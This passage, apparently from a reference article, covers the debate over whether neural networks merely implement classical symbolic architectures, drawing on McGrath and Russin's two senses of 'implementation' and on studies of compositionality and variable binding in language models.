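McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, reply that this argument uses "implementation" in two senses. In the strict sense, a network implements a program that was fully specified in advance, and every step of the program corresponds to a state of the network. Such a network could teach us nothing new about the program. In the loose sense, a network implements compositionality if it has some kind of compositional structure, and researchers may still have much to learn about which kind. McGrath and Russin accuse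 Fodor and Pylyshyn of classifying networks as implementations in the loose sense and then dismissing them as if they were implementations in the strict sense.

They compare cognitive scientists to people trying to learn chess by watching it. The shape of a pawn has nothing to do with the rules, since one could play with coconuts instead. But an observer who sees eight identical pieces in the front row has a good clue that they all move alike.

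Russin, McGrath and colleagues say that to count as a real alternative to a classical architecture, a network would have to behave compositionally while its representations bore no resemblance to classical symbols and rules. It would merely implement a classical architecture if its representations exactly matched a fully specified symbolic theory. They expect most networks to fall somewhere in between. They also reject defining a classical architecture as anything that behaves compositionally, because the classical theory would then only redescribe the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

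Researchers disagree about how close current networks are to symbol systems, and Vegner and colleagues cite both sides. Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that language models can already encode and process symbols. Klaus Greff and others argued in 2020 that networks lack human-level compositional generalisation because they cannot solve the binding problem. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), which Pavlick co-wrote, supports her view only in part. The networks it tested fitted many predictions of Fodor's theory of concepts, but the study found no causal connection between their representations of parts and their representations of wholes.

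The experiments on binding, which came after Greff's paper, count against the claim that networks cannot bind at all. But the tags are not quite variables. A computer program retrieves the tenth of twenty values as reliably as the first, whereas the language models tracked position less reliably in the middle of a list. A program can also use the same table of facts for both steps of a question, but Wang's network needed a second copy. Neither implements an ordinary symbolic program in the strict sense. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, so some of these departures from classical theory may interest psychologists, although similar errors need not have the same cause.
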